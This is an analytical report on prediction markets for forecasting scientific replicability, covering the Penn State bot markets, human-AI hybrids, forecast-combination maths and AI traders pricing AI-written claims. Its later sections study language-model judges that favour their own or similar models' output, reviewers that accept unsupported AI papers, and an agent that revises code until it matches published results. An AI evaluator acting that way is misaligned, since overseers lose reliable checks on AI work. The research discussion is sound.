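Software turns each paper into 41 numbers, called features, and the bots trade on those without reading the paper. Rajtmajer and colleagues list 13 bibliographic features such as citation counts, ten that cover the paper's subject, its funding and how other papers cite it, seven statistical ones such as the p-value and sample size, six about the journal and five about the authors. For the charity claim, a bot could consider a small sample and a much-cited author, but not whether a picture of eyes is likely to change how people behave.

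Nakshatri, Menon and colleagues (2021), in *Design and Analysis of a Synthetic Prediction Market using Dynamic Convex Sets*, set out the trading rule. Each bot represents one past paper with a known replication outcome. If that paper replicated, the bot can buy only "will replicate" contracts, and if it failed, the bot can buy only "will not replicate" contracts. The bot values its contract at

$$v = \sigma\Big(\alpha\Big[1-\sum_j \theta_j (x_j-h_j)^2\Big] + w(p-p_0) + c\Big),$$

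where *x* stands for the new paper's features, *h* for the features of the bot's own paper, and *p* − *p*₀ for the change in the contract's price since the market opened. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and each θ sets how much a difference in one feature matters.

The part in square brackets is positive only for papers close to the bot's own, in a region of the feature space shaped like a stretched sphere. If α is 3 and *w* and *c* are zero, the bot values its contract at 0.95 for an identical paper, 0.50 for a paper on the edge of the region, and 0.05 for a paper at twice the squared distance of the edge. The bot buys one contract whenever its valuation is far enough above the cost. An LMSR sets the prices.

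A genetic algorithm chooses the bots' settings. The bots trade on papers with known outcomes, and the algorithm deletes the bots that lose money. It then makes new bots by mixing the survivors' settings and adding random changes, and repeats this over many generations. For the 2023 markets, the group trained its bots on 402 replications, of which 252 were in psychology and only five in education.

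Nakshatri and colleagues prove that such a market can reproduce the outcomes of any finite set of past papers, provided that no two papers with identical features have different outcomes. The proof does not show that the market can predict the outcomes of new papers, and the Penn State system failed SCORE's test of prediction. In the proof, each past paper has its own small region, and a new paper may fall outside all of them, as most papers did in the earlier test of the bots.

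### The 2022 pilot

The group first put people into its markets in 2022. *A prototype hybrid prediction market for estimating replicability of published work* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2023) describes three events in which 33 graduate students traded on 12 claims. The mean absolute error, which is the average gap between the final price and the outcome, was 0.497 with people and 0.552 without them. That difference could easily be chance. Both results were also poor. The Brier scores, recalculated from the published prices, are 0.272 with people and 0.315 without them, both worse than the 0.25 that a constant price of 0.50 would have scored.

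When the bots were alone, they made no trades on five of the 12 claims. Once people joined, bots traded on four of those five. Under the trading rule, a person's trade can prompt a bot to buy in two ways. If the trade lowers a contract's price below the bot's valuation, the bot may buy, and its purchase reflects its own assessment of the paper. But if *w* is positive, a rising price also raises the bot's valuation, and the bot's purchase then only amplifies the person's trade. A sponsor who counted those two trades as separate opinions would overestimate the evidence behind the price.

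People may also have followed the bots without realising it. Chakravorti and colleagues interviewed eight participants, five of whom had a probability in mind before trading began. Several said they later changed their minds when the price moved the other way. All eight said the bots had no effect on their behaviour, because they knew nothing about how the bots worked. But bots made some of the trades that moved those prices.

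### The 2023 markets

The larger experiment took place in April 2023, and *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* reported the results in May 2026. The group tested its markets on 30 SCORE claims whose outcomes were still unpublished, five from each of six fields.

The experiment's 97 human participants were PhD students, faculty or other researchers with PhDs. They received the papers two days in advance, and each market stayed open for 12 hours. Each bot had $500 per market and each person had $25. Every trade was for a single contract. In each one-second step, the system processed the bots' orders before the people's. Participants earned $40 for taking part. They also kept the final value of their holdings in one of the five markets, chosen at random, if they had made at least three trades.

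The group ran a hybrid market and a bot-only market for every claim. For the 15 claims in economics, sociology and psychology, it also ran a human-only market. The paper reports mean absolute errors, where lower is better.

| Field | People only | Hybrid | Bots only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.414 | 0.411 | 0.452 |
| Sociology | 0.536 | 0.424 | 0.472 |
| Psychology | 0.378 | 0.523 | 0.528 |
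| Marketing | – | 0.490 | 0.430 |
| Political science | – | 0.386 | 0.480 |
| Education | – | 0.488 | 0.458 |

The paper concludes that hybrids consistently matched or beat both alternatives, but its own figures contradict this. People alone did much better in psychology, and bots alone did better in marketing and education. A review on PREreview, a site for comments on preprints, makes the same objection and adds that five claims per field are too few to rank anything. (The reviewers used language models to help write it.)

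### What the prices show

Mean absolute error is a bad measure for these markets because it rewards prices more extreme than the true probability. If a claim has a 57% chance of replicating, a price of *q* has an expected absolute error of 0.57(1 − *q*) + 0.43*q*, or 0.57 − 0.14*q*, which is lowest when *q* is 1. Seventeen of the 30 claims replicated, so pricing every claim at 1 would have produced a mean absolute error of 0.433, lower than the bots' overall figure of 0.470 and the hybrids' 0.454. The Brier score of those prices would also be 0.433, far worse than the 0.25 from pricing every claim at 0.50.

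The bots' prices hardly varied. All 30 were between 0.61 and 0.76, so the bots predicted replication every time. Their average price was 0.67 for the claims that replicated and 0.66 for the claims that failed. The paper doesn't discuss this. The prices may have varied so little because the group tuned the newer bots to take part in more markets. Larger regions let bots trade on more papers, but if the regions are too large, mostly the same bots trade on every paper and the prices are similar.

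The Brier scores in the next table are recalculated from the published prices and outcomes.

| Forecast | All 30 claims | The 15 claims with all three markets |
|---|---|---|
| Bots only | 0.249 | 0.262 |
| Hybrid | 0.246 | 0.258 |
| People only | – | 0.244 |
| Average of the bots-only and people-only prices | – | 0.239 |
| Always 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Across all 30 claims, the hybrids beat the bots by 0.003, with a standard error of about 0.025. A constant price of 0.567, the share of these claims that replicated, would have done as well as the hybrids, though nobody knew that share in advance.

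The hybrid markets' tiny lead came entirely from less inflated prices, which were too high by an average of 0.08, compared with 0.10 in the bot markets. Subtracting those averages gives both sets of prices a score of 0.239. Human traders made the prices more varied, and five hybrid prices ended below 0.50, but three of those five claims replicated.

The people-only score depends on a probable error in the paper. For one sociology claim, the table lists a people-only price of 0.23 but records the market's prediction as "replicated". The prices of a claim's two contracts sum to 1, so 0.23 may be the price of the "will not replicate" contract. If so, the people-only price for replication was 0.77, the same as in the hybrid market, and the people-only score improves from 0.244 to 0.208. With only 15 claims, even that score would not be clearly better than the hybrids'.

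In markets on psychology claims, bots can dilute what people know. On one claim that failed to replicate, the market closed at 0.17 with only people, 0.71 with only bots and 0.57 with both. Across the five psychology claims, the recalculated Brier score was 0.193 for people, 0.308 for bots and 0.322 for hybrids. The people had evidently noticed something that the 41 features didn't capture, but the hybrid price didn't reflect it.

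Averaging the prices from separate human and AI markets would have scored 0.239, compared with 0.258 for the hybrids. With the sociology price at 0.77, the average would score 0.223, still better than the hybrids but worse than people alone. These differences could also be due to chance, but they give no reason to think that trading in one market combined the two groups' knowledge better than averaging their prices would have.

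No published experiment seems to have had people and current language models trade the same replication contracts. Language models can read the whole paper and search for related work, so they would probably forecast better than these bots. Their information would also overlap more with that of human traders, who read the same papers.

### What people can add

A researcher may know things that aren't in any document an AI trader can read. Failed replications often go unpublished, but a psychologist may have heard about three of them at conferences. She may also know that a laboratory tends to drop inconvenient participants, or that a questionnaire stops working when people fill it in on a phone. A better model would not remove this advantage, but an AI system could ask researchers for the information directly, so they would not necessarily need to trade.

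People can also catch errors shared by a whole model family. Suppose every copy of a model assigns the charity finding a high probability because textbooks repeat it. A person who runs charity appeals might point out that the original collection box stood next to a staffed desk, so donors were being watched anyway.

Settlement needs a person for another reason. If a replication finds the effect with a p-value of 0.049 after the team has excluded a few participants for reasons not in its plan, someone has to decide whether the contract pays. Traders can question a named person, ask about conflicts of interest and appeal to the sponsor. A model from the same family as most of the traders might misread the plan in the same way they did, and the mistake would look like a correct forecast. But the people who settle contracts should not trade in them, so having a person settle contracts doesn't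 make a market hybrid.

### How much a weaker trader is worth

A person can improve the price even if she forecasts worse than the AI traders. Suppose a crowd of AI traders has an error variance of 0.50 and a person has an error variance of 1.00. Their errors have a correlation of *r* = 0.1, so the covariance is 0.1 × √(0.50 × 1.00) = 0.071. If the price gives the person a weight of *k* and the AI crowd 1 − *k*, its error variance is

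$$0.50(1-k)^2 + 1.00\,k^2 + 2(0.071)\,k(1-k).$$

This is lowest when

$$k = \frac{0.50-0.071}{0.50+1.00-2(0.071)} = 0.32.$$

The best weighting therefore puts about 32% on the person and cuts the variance from 0.50 to 0.36. Adding a second AI crowd that is as accurate as the first, and whose errors have a 0.7 correlation with the first's, would cut the variance only to 0.425.

For example, suppose the AI crowd has a Brier score of 0.230, of which 0.200 is due to unavoidable chance. The person alone would score 0.260, worse than someone who always says 0.50. Combining the two forecasts with the best weights would give a score of 0.222.

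The person's value depends heavily on her independence.

| Correlation between the person's errors and the AI crowd's | Best weight on the person | Error variance of the combination |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 32% | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 27% | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 18% | 0.47 |
| 0.71 | 0% | 0.50 |

In general, the person is worth including if the correlation between her errors and the AI crowd's is below the ratio of the crowd's typical error to hers, which here is √0.50, or about 0.71.

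A market won't automatically give traders these weights. In Barbu and Lay's market, the price is an average weighted by budgets, so a person with $25 facing an AI crowd with $500 would have a weight of 5%. The variance would be 0.46, and the market would miss nearly three-quarters of the possible gain. The person would need about $230 to reach her best weight. The Penn State markets used a different rule, but their budgets were just as unequal, and each market had many bots.

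### How independent people's errors are

The best evidence on forecasts of research results comes from *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026), which compared human and GPT-5 forecasts of effect sizes in 43 social science survey experiments. The correlation between human and GPT-5 errors was 0.22, far lower than most correlations between the errors of different language models. If human and AI errors on replication claims were as weakly correlated, human forecasts would be valuable even if they were noticeably less accurate.

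Byun and Wilder also report a correlation of 0.96 on ForecastBench questions, but this figure is hard to trust. The human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514, about twice the error from always answering 0.50, which suggests a problem with the data or how the researchers coded them. Like Spiro, they define error as forecast minus outcome, which inflates the correlation.

Their main result concerns a sponsor who doesn't know how good the AI is. This is the normal position in replication research, where anyone can collect AI forecasts cheaply but outcomes are rare. Let δ be the lowest plausible covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth, γ the highest plausible covariance between the AI's errors and the human errors, and *s* the share of the variation in human forecasts that is noise. Using the AI's forecasts is then guaranteed to help only if

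$$\gamma < \delta s.$$

If the AI's errors are negatively correlated with the human errors, even a slightly informative AI passes this test. If the correlation is positive, the AI has to be more accurate or the people noisier. On the survey experiments, the guaranteed method reduced the squared error of the adjusted human forecasts by only about 3%. When the researchers prompted GPT-5 to take a contrarian view, its errors became negatively correlated with the human errors and the reduction doubled to about 6%, even though GPT-5's forecasts got worse. Other prompts did not make the correlation negative.

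In at least one scientific field, people have improved the forecasts of models that outperformed them. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024), 171 neuroscience experts tried to tell real abstracts from versions with altered results. Three Llama 2 models did better than the experts, but adding a human judgement improved every combination of these models.

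Adding a person helped reliably only when Yáñez and colleagues took into account how sure each judge was. A market can use confidence because traders choose how much to bet. The psychologist who knows of three failed replications of a claim can put most of her money on that claim and ignore claims she knows nothing about. A survey that weights everyone's answers equally would lose this information. But the Penn State design limited people to $25 per market, so they could not move money from one claim to another.

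Results from other fields are mixed. Science of Intelligence's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, on written case descriptions, adding one AI model to a group of doctors, or one doctor to a group of models, substantially improved diagnoses because doctors and models made different errors. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, human-AI teams did not beat the best model at ranking 30 crowdfunding projects. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual results, and no human evaluator did better than 0.45. A person that far behind would deserve much weight in a combined ranking only if their errors were very different from the model's. Yáñez and colleagues chose weaker models for the same reason, since people would have little to correct in the work of a vastly superior teammate.

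People's errors may also become less distinctive as models improve. Peng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jeddi and co-authors in which the more accurate models made forecasts closer to those of human crowds. Some convergence is inevitable, because forecasters who get closer to the truth also get closer to each other. It would make human traders less useful only if their remaining errors also became more like the models' errors.

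### When people copy the AI

Concern that AI advice would make people think alike is older than ChatGPT. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021), in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, combined experiments with simulations and found that AI advice made individuals more accurate but reduced the knowledge they had that the AI lacked. In the simulations, groups with AI advice were far less effective than groups without it. Personalising the advice, instead of giving everyone the same advice, avoided much of the damage. The AI in that study was not a language model that people could question, so the size of the effect may be different with one.

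*AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) reports a more encouraging experiment with language models. The 991 participants answered six forecasting questions, and some could consult an assistant designed to forecast well, while others could consult one designed to forecast badly. Both assistants improved accuracy, by 24% to 28% compared with the control group, and there was no consistent evidence that they made the crowd's forecasts less diverse. However, six questions are too few to rule out a loss of diversity, and one unusual question strongly affected the results. Even the bad assistant helped, which suggests that some of the benefit came from the conversation rather than the forecasts.

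Spiro tested whether language models had influenced human forecasts on Metaculus. He checked whether the crowd's forecasts on 179 questions, which were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, moved towards the answers that language models give. They did, but only as much as expected if people were learning the truth. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and it measured the crowd's forecasts in early 2023, when few people had used these models for long.

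Spiro also found that before ChatGPT, the human crowd was already too confident about roughly the same topics as the models. The comparison covers only five topics, but if the pattern holds up, people and models share some errors because the models learned from human writing, and keeping people away from AI advice would not remove those errors.

People in a market can copy the AI traders without anyone noticing. Suppose the AI price of the charity claim is 0.70 and a person's own estimate is 0.40. If she moves halfway to the price, she still sells, but roughly half as much. If she defers completely, she doesn't trade, and the market has no record of her doubts. Asking a language model about the paper first could do more harm than looking at the price. If she adopts the model's errors, she may trade confidently on a mistake that the AI traders have already made.

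*Wisdom of the silicon crowd* provides evidence about the reverse case, in which models copy humans. Forecasts by two older models, GPT-4 and Claude 2, became 17% to 28% more accurate when the models saw the median human forecast. But averaging separate human and machine forecasts was even more accurate. The recalculated Penn State scores support the same conclusion.

### When people stop trading

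People might also leave a hybrid market because they lose money. In theory, a person whose trades improve the price should make a profit. In the earlier example, the AI crowd has a Brier score of 0.230 and the person 0.260. If her trades are too small to move the price and she buys or sells 100 contracts for each full point of disagreement, she trades about 29 contracts on a typical claim. At an error correlation of 0.1, she makes an average profit of about $2.60 per claim. If the correlation rises to 0.8 and her accuracy stays the same, she loses about $0.40. Her profit reaches zero at a correlation of 0.71, the same point at which her trades stop improving the price.

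This is reassuring about the price but not about the number of human traders. A researcher who spends an hour on a paper is unlikely to keep trading for a $2.60 profit, and random gains and losses would obscure even that profit for a long time. The AI traders have much lower costs and can act within seconds of any new publication, so people would have to rely on information that the AI traders cannot get. That may be efficient, but it would leave few human traders to notice when the AI traders share an error.

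Participants in the Penn State events made a profit in the randomly chosen market 88 times out of 214 (41%), counting each event separately because many people joined more than one. In some of the other cases, they made no trades. The paper does not report how much money people lost to the bots, so the figure is only weak evidence that bots drive people away. The participants also traded with the organisers' money, and people using their own savings would be less patient with losses.

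General forecasting contests suggest that casual traders would struggle most. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that a bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 33rd in a field of 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, and also 33rd among the 54 forecasters who answered more than three-quarters of the questions. The first ranking probably overstates the bot's skill, because people who answer only a few questions have little chance to score well. Even so, the bot was competitive with regular forecasters, although its model was already well behind the frontier. Stronger bots would presumably win money from most people who trade on widely available information.

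### Keeping human estimates separate

A sponsor can protect people's independence by asking for their estimates before they see a price. Each person would read the paper, write down a probability and a reason, and then join the market. The sponsor could compare each person's first estimate with her later trades to see how much she deferred to the AI. She could still consult a language model at home before giving her estimate, but the sponsor could ask her to disclose it.

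Another option is to run a people-only market next to an AI-only market and publish a weighted average of the two prices. Human traders would then not have to compete with faster programs, and the sponsor could choose the weights instead of leaving them to the traders' budgets. However, this requires a second subsidy and prevents a person with decisive evidence from correcting the AI price directly. In such cases, the sponsor could have the AI traders read the human traders' written reasons and revise their forecasts, while keeping the original forecasts on record.

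People can cover only a small part of the literature under either design. If 100 researchers each read five papers a month, they could give one human estimate to each of 500 claims, equal to about 1% of the number of papers submitted to arXiv in October 2026. The sponsor should assign most of that work to claims where the AI traders agree but the original p-value is weak, or where a wrong price would do serious harm. It should choose the rest at random to learn whether people also catch errors in claims that look safe.

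## AI traders pricing claims made by AI

An AI research system could write the charity paper as well as trade on it. Suppose such a system analyses donation records and reports that pictures of eyes raise donations, but its code counts some donors twice. AI traders built on the same model family then price the claim. If they share the system's weaknesses, they may also miss the double counting and set the price too high.

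### How author and traders fail together

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own or similar models' output too highly, often because the writing style is familiar. The traders could also miss the double counting, as the author did. Or the traders and the author could rely on the same mistaken source, such as an earlier study with fabricated data.

These failures affect prices differently. Suppose a claim like this one would normally trade at 0.60. A preference for familiar style adds a premium of, say, 0.05 to every AI-written claim, and a sponsor that knows the average premium can subtract it. A shared blind spot leaves the price at 0.60 when the chance of replication is really 0.10. No constant adjustment fixes that, because other, sound claims are already priced correctly. A mistaken source pushes the price up. If a trader finds the fabricated study and treats it as evidence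 that would justify 0.70 by itself, the odds rise from 1.5 to 3.5 and the price from 0.60 to 0.78. The trader's search seems to confirm the claim independently, but the claim's author relied on the same study.

Removing the author's name stops traders from reacting to it, but they can still react to the wording. They will also still miss the double counting and trust the fabricated study.

### Takagi's experiment

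Takagi's *Can LLM Prediction Markets Separate Novel Research from Noise?* reports a small experiment that comes close to AI traders pricing claims made by AI. It used 35 claims that an autonomous research agent had written in April 2026, mostly about how to automate research. Five copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, estimated the probability that each claim was true. They were prompted to act as a sceptic, an optimist, a methodologist, a domain expert and a forecaster who started from a base rate of 60%. On the 17 claims with usable labels, the average of the five forecasts had a Brier score of 0.177.

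Takagi calls this average a market price, but the five personas did not trade. They had no budgets, so the average gave the sceptic, which scored 0.289, the same weight as the base-rate forecaster, which scored 0.145 (lower is better). The sceptic's score contradicts the write-up's claim that every persona beat 0.25. All five personas used the same model, and some answers defaulted to 0.50 because the program could not read the model's output.

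The labels are a bigger problem. Some claims had a status of "verified", "killed" or "parked". Takagi counted a claim that was still open as true if the research agent's own confidence in it was at least 0.7, and as false if it was below 0.5. A trader could therefore score well on these claims by agreeing with the research agent. The traders may also have seen the answers, since Takagi says they read the full file on each claim, which contained the agent's confidence and the claim's status. He doesn't mention removing either.

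| Average forecast | Claims | Share counted as true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.4 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 6 | 50% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 8 | 87.5% |
| 0.8–1.0 | 2 | 100% |

These counts add up to 18 claims, not 17, and 13 of the 18 counted as true. Depending on which entry is wrong, always forecasting the share of claims that counted as true would have scored between 0.18 and 0.21. Knowing that share requires hindsight, but always forecasting 0.60, the starting point in one persona's prompt, would have scored about 0.21. With so few claims, a score of 0.177 is not clearly better than either constant forecast.

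Takagi also highlights one "surprising" claim, which the traders priced at 0.28 but which counted as true. The claim was that an earlier finding by the research agent was statistically fragile. The agent's confidence in the claim was 0.78, so this may be only a disagreement between two AI systems. Takagi acknowledges the circular labels, the shared model and the lack of incentives. The experiment shows that such a test can be run for less than $0.50, but it provides little evidence about whether AI traders can find the errors in AI research.

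### Familiar style or shared mistakes

Better evidence comes from studies of language models as judges. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarised news articles and then chose between unlabelled summaries. GPT-4 recognised its own work 73.5% of the time. When two models judged the same pairs, their preferences for their own summaries added up to more than 100%, so quality alone can't explain them. Fine-tuning that made a model better at recognising its own summaries also made it favour them more.

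On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also switched their preferences when the researchers swapped the labels naming each summary's writer. But the models were worse at recognizing their own summaries when they saw one summary at a time, which is how a trader would usually see a claim.

Disguising the style of answers reduces a model's preference for its own only up to a point. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) asked five models to judge answers to reading-comprehension questions. Replacing two words of a judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to prefer that answer when it was wrong. But when each judge rewrote the competing answer in its own style, which should have removed the remaining clues to authorship, the preference for its own wrong answers increased. With no difference in style, the judges chose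 the answer they agreed with.

A model's preference for its own work can also be justified. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, coding and factual questions with known answers, and looked at cases where either the judge or a competing model was right, but not both. When Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest judge, preferred its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But it usually missed its own mistakes, still choosing its own answer 86% of the time when that answer was wrong.

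Much of this apparent self-preference may have nothing to do with who wrote the answer. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) replaced each judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Subtracting this control left only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference across 37,448 comparisons. On factual questions, for example, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62% and other models' wrong answers about 43%. They attribute most of the effect to judges' uncertainty on questions the judges can't answer. Reasoning before the verdict, which had reduced the problem in Chen and colleagues' tests, helped only inconsistently.

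For a market, this makes the shared blind spot look more dangerous than self-preference, because a trader that can't detect the double counting will miss it whoever wrote the paper. But the judges in these studies are much less capable than today's best models, and newer models would make fewer such mistakes.

Judges also favour models that resemble them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity of two models as

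$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where *c*<sub>obs</sub> is how often their answers agree and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Nine judges then marked 39 models' answers to difficult exam questions as right or wrong. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher its marks. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

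### AI reviewers and AI-written papers

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested AI reviewers on whole papers. They matched 100 human papers submitted to a machine-learning conference with 100 papers that DeepSeek models wrote on the same topics. Nobody ran the experiments in the AI papers. The DeepSeek models predicted the results, and the researchers capped the predicted improvements at those in the matching human papers.

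| Reviewer | AI papers' advantage (10-point scale) | Human papers accepted | AI papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.33 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.17 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.14 | 47% | 71% |

The DeepSeek reviewer's scores favoured DeepSeek's papers no more than GPT-5.5's scores did, so bias towards a reviewer's own model family doesn't fully explain the gap in scores. The acceptance rates are more worrying for a market than that gap, because the reviewers accepted most of the papers even though they contained no evidence for their predicted results. Some of those results might still hold up.

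People who didn't know who had written the papers disagreed with the AI reviewers more often than not. On the 15 pairs where the AI reviewers had most favoured the AI paper, people preferred the human paper in 17 of 30 judgements and the AI paper in 10, with three ties. The check was small, and choosing the most extreme pairs made disagreement more likely, because some of those gaps were probably partly luck.

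*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026), a much larger study, attributes the apparent favouritism to differences in paper quality. It analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from machine-learning conferences, using word frequencies to detect AI assistance. AI-assisted reviews gave higher ratings than human reviews did, by 0.25 points for human papers and 0.63 points for AI-assisted ones. Among reviews of the same paper, the difference between these two figures shrank from 0.38 to 0.10 and was no longer statistically significant. AI-assisted reviewers were lenient towards weak papers in general, and AI-assisted papers were more often weak.

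This largely clears the reviewers of favouritism, but it doesn't help the sponsor much. If AI traders overprice weak claims and AI systems write many weak claims, AI-written claims will be overpriced on average, even if their authorship is hidden. Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o review papers without human help. Its ratings were nearly always between 6 and 7, whatever the quality of the paper, so a trader like that would barely distinguish strong claims from weak ones.

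A paper's style can affect its AI review score even when the science stays the same. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, gave a language model a paper and its AI review and asked it to rewrite the paper. The rewrites raised AI review scores by an average of 0.45 points. AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Human scores can be wrong too, but the gap suggests that AI reviewers share standards that people don't.

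Those standards may work against corrections. In Li and colleagues' tests, papers that exposed failures or risks scored 0.3 to 0.5 points lower than papers on new methods with the same human ratings. Takagi's traders similarly gave a low probability to a claim that an earlier finding was fragile. This is only one claim, but if AI traders generally distrust negative findings, they will be slow to correct each other.

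AI reviewers with the same blind spots can agree and still be wrong, yet researchers sometimes treat agreement as proof that the reviews are sound. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude score 75 AI-written papers, and presents a correlation of 0.907 between Gemini's and Claude's scores as validation. But the reviewers gave even the best system an average below 2.5 out of 5, so AI reviewers don't always overrate AI work.

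*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) has a similar weakness. It describes The AI Scientist, which writes complete machine-learning papers, and an Automated Reviewer that scores them. The reviewer's decisions on conference papers agreed with human decisions about as well as human reviewers agreed with each other. The paper then uses the reviewer's scores as evidence that newer models write better papers. They probably do, but the reviewer was tested on conference submissions, which may rarely contain the errors typical of AI-written papers.

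### When an AI also settles the contract

Replications are slow, so a sponsor may instead have a model read the paper and decide whether the claim holds. Suppose the claim based on double-counted donors trades at 0.60 and would fail a replication. If the model misses the double-counting, as the author did, it will settle the claim as true.

| Trader | Profit if a replication settles the contract | Profit if the model settles it |
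|---|---|---|
| Misses the mistake and buys | −0.60 | +0.40 |
| Finds the mistake and sells | +0.60 | −0.40 |
| Finds the mistake, expects the model to miss it, and buys | −0.60 | +0.40 |

When an AI model settles the contracts, traders profit by predicting its verdict. Honest sceptics who bet against an error that the model shares lose money until they stop trading or start predicting verdicts too. If the sponsor announces which model will settle the contracts, a trader can run that model on the paper a few times instead of researching the claim.

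Such a market can look excellent. Let *t* be the share of claims that are true, *a* the probability that the settling model accepts a true claim, and *m* the probability that it accepts a false one. The share of contracts that pay is

$$v = ta + (1-t)m.$$

If half the claims are true and the model judging them accepts 90% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones, 75% of contracts pay. A price of 0.75 on every claim would be perfectly calibrated against the verdicts and have a Brier score of 0.19, which meets the Center for Open Science's target of 0.20. The same prices would score 0.31 against the truth, which is worse than pricing every claim at 0.50.

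Goel and colleagues' experiment resembles AI settlement because the judges had no answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. The formats differ, so the marks and the accuracies aren't directly comparable. But the judge ranked the two models in the wrong order and probably marked far too many of both models' answers as correct, so a market settled by it would have paid traders for making the same mistakes.

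### Re-running the analysis

Automated reproduction partly solves this problem, because the model has to work with the data as well as read the paper. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (Kubota, Yakura and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes checks on existing data from tests on new data. Re-running the same analysis can reveal coding errors, and trying other reasonable analyses shows whether the result depends on one choice. A replication contract settles on whether the effect appears again, which only new data can show. For the charity claim, a re-analysis could catch the double counting, but not invented donations or an effect that was a fluke in one city.

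The largest test so far is Holtdirk and colleagues' study of June 2026, which covered 180 papers from the social and behavioural sciences. Claude Opus 4.7 received each paper, its claim and a dataset, but not the original code, and wrote its own analysis five times. It produced a usable effect size for 169 papers. It reached the same conclusion as the original study in 80% of these, and its effect size was within 0.05 standard deviations of the original in 24%.

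For 82 papers, the researchers could compare the model with people who had re-analysed the same data.

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | Human analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion as the original | 95% | 83% |
| Effect size within 0.05 | 40% | 28% |
| Effect size within 0.20 | 65% | 66% |

Closer agreement with the original doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy. The human analysts were free to choose their own methods, and some of their disagreements may have been justified. The model's effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the published ones but only 0.11 with the human analysts'. Removing the methods section, or everything except the abstract, hardly changed how often the model matched the published effect. Holtdirk and colleagues suggest that the model may be guided mainly by the claim and the structure of the dataset. If so, a model that re-analyses an AI-written paper might easily repeat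 the author's choices.

A sponsor shouldn't use re-analysis to settle contracts on replication. If contracts paid whenever the re-analysis supported the claim, about 80% would pay, but only a little over half of the SCORE claims in the Predicting Replicability Challenge replicated. Although the samples differ, prices that were accurate for re-analysis could be about 0.25 too high as forecasts of replication. The sponsor could offer separate contracts on re-analysis and replication.

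Automated checks also make mistakes. Holtdirk and colleagues found impossibly large effects in 20 of 6,300 runs. Nine came from a program that reported a rank sum of 15 as a *z*-score. Those errors were easy to spot, but a plausible wrong number would not be. Kubota and colleagues' prototype compares its results with the published table and revises its code until a separate language model call scores the match at 95 or more out of 100, or it runs out of attempts. This is a good way to reconstruct the original analysis, but a match is weak evidence that the analysis was right, because the program keeps searching for the published answer. Kubota and colleagues also cite an experiment by Brodeur and co-authors in which AI-led teams were substantially worse than human or AI-assisted teams at finding errors in code and data, particularly conceptual ones.

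Still, a sponsor can require every AI-written claim to come with raw data and code that runs. AI systems can supply these more easily than most human authors, since they already work in code. This rule would have excluded all 100 of Li and colleagues' AI-written papers, which had no experiments behind them, before any trader had to judge the prose.

### Other model families and planted errors

AI traders from a different model family than the author's should catch some errors that models from the author's own family miss. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from human reviewers and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Two AI reviewers of the same paper overlapped on 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for two human reviewers.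 Even so, most of one model's criticisms were missing from another's review. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned.

But models from different families can still share errors. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models also tended to make the same errors as two judges of another kind, called decision models. A sponsor should therefore test traders on questions with known answers and choose those whose errors differ from the author model's.

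A sponsor can test directly whether traders can see flaws by planting a known mistake in a copy of a sound paper and comparing the prices of the two. If the sound paper trades at 0.65 and the flawed copy at 0.60, the traders have mostly missed the mistake. The sponsor can settle contracts on the flawed copies immediately, so traders that find errors profit without waiting for a replication. A few dozen copies would give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. With 50 copies, a rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

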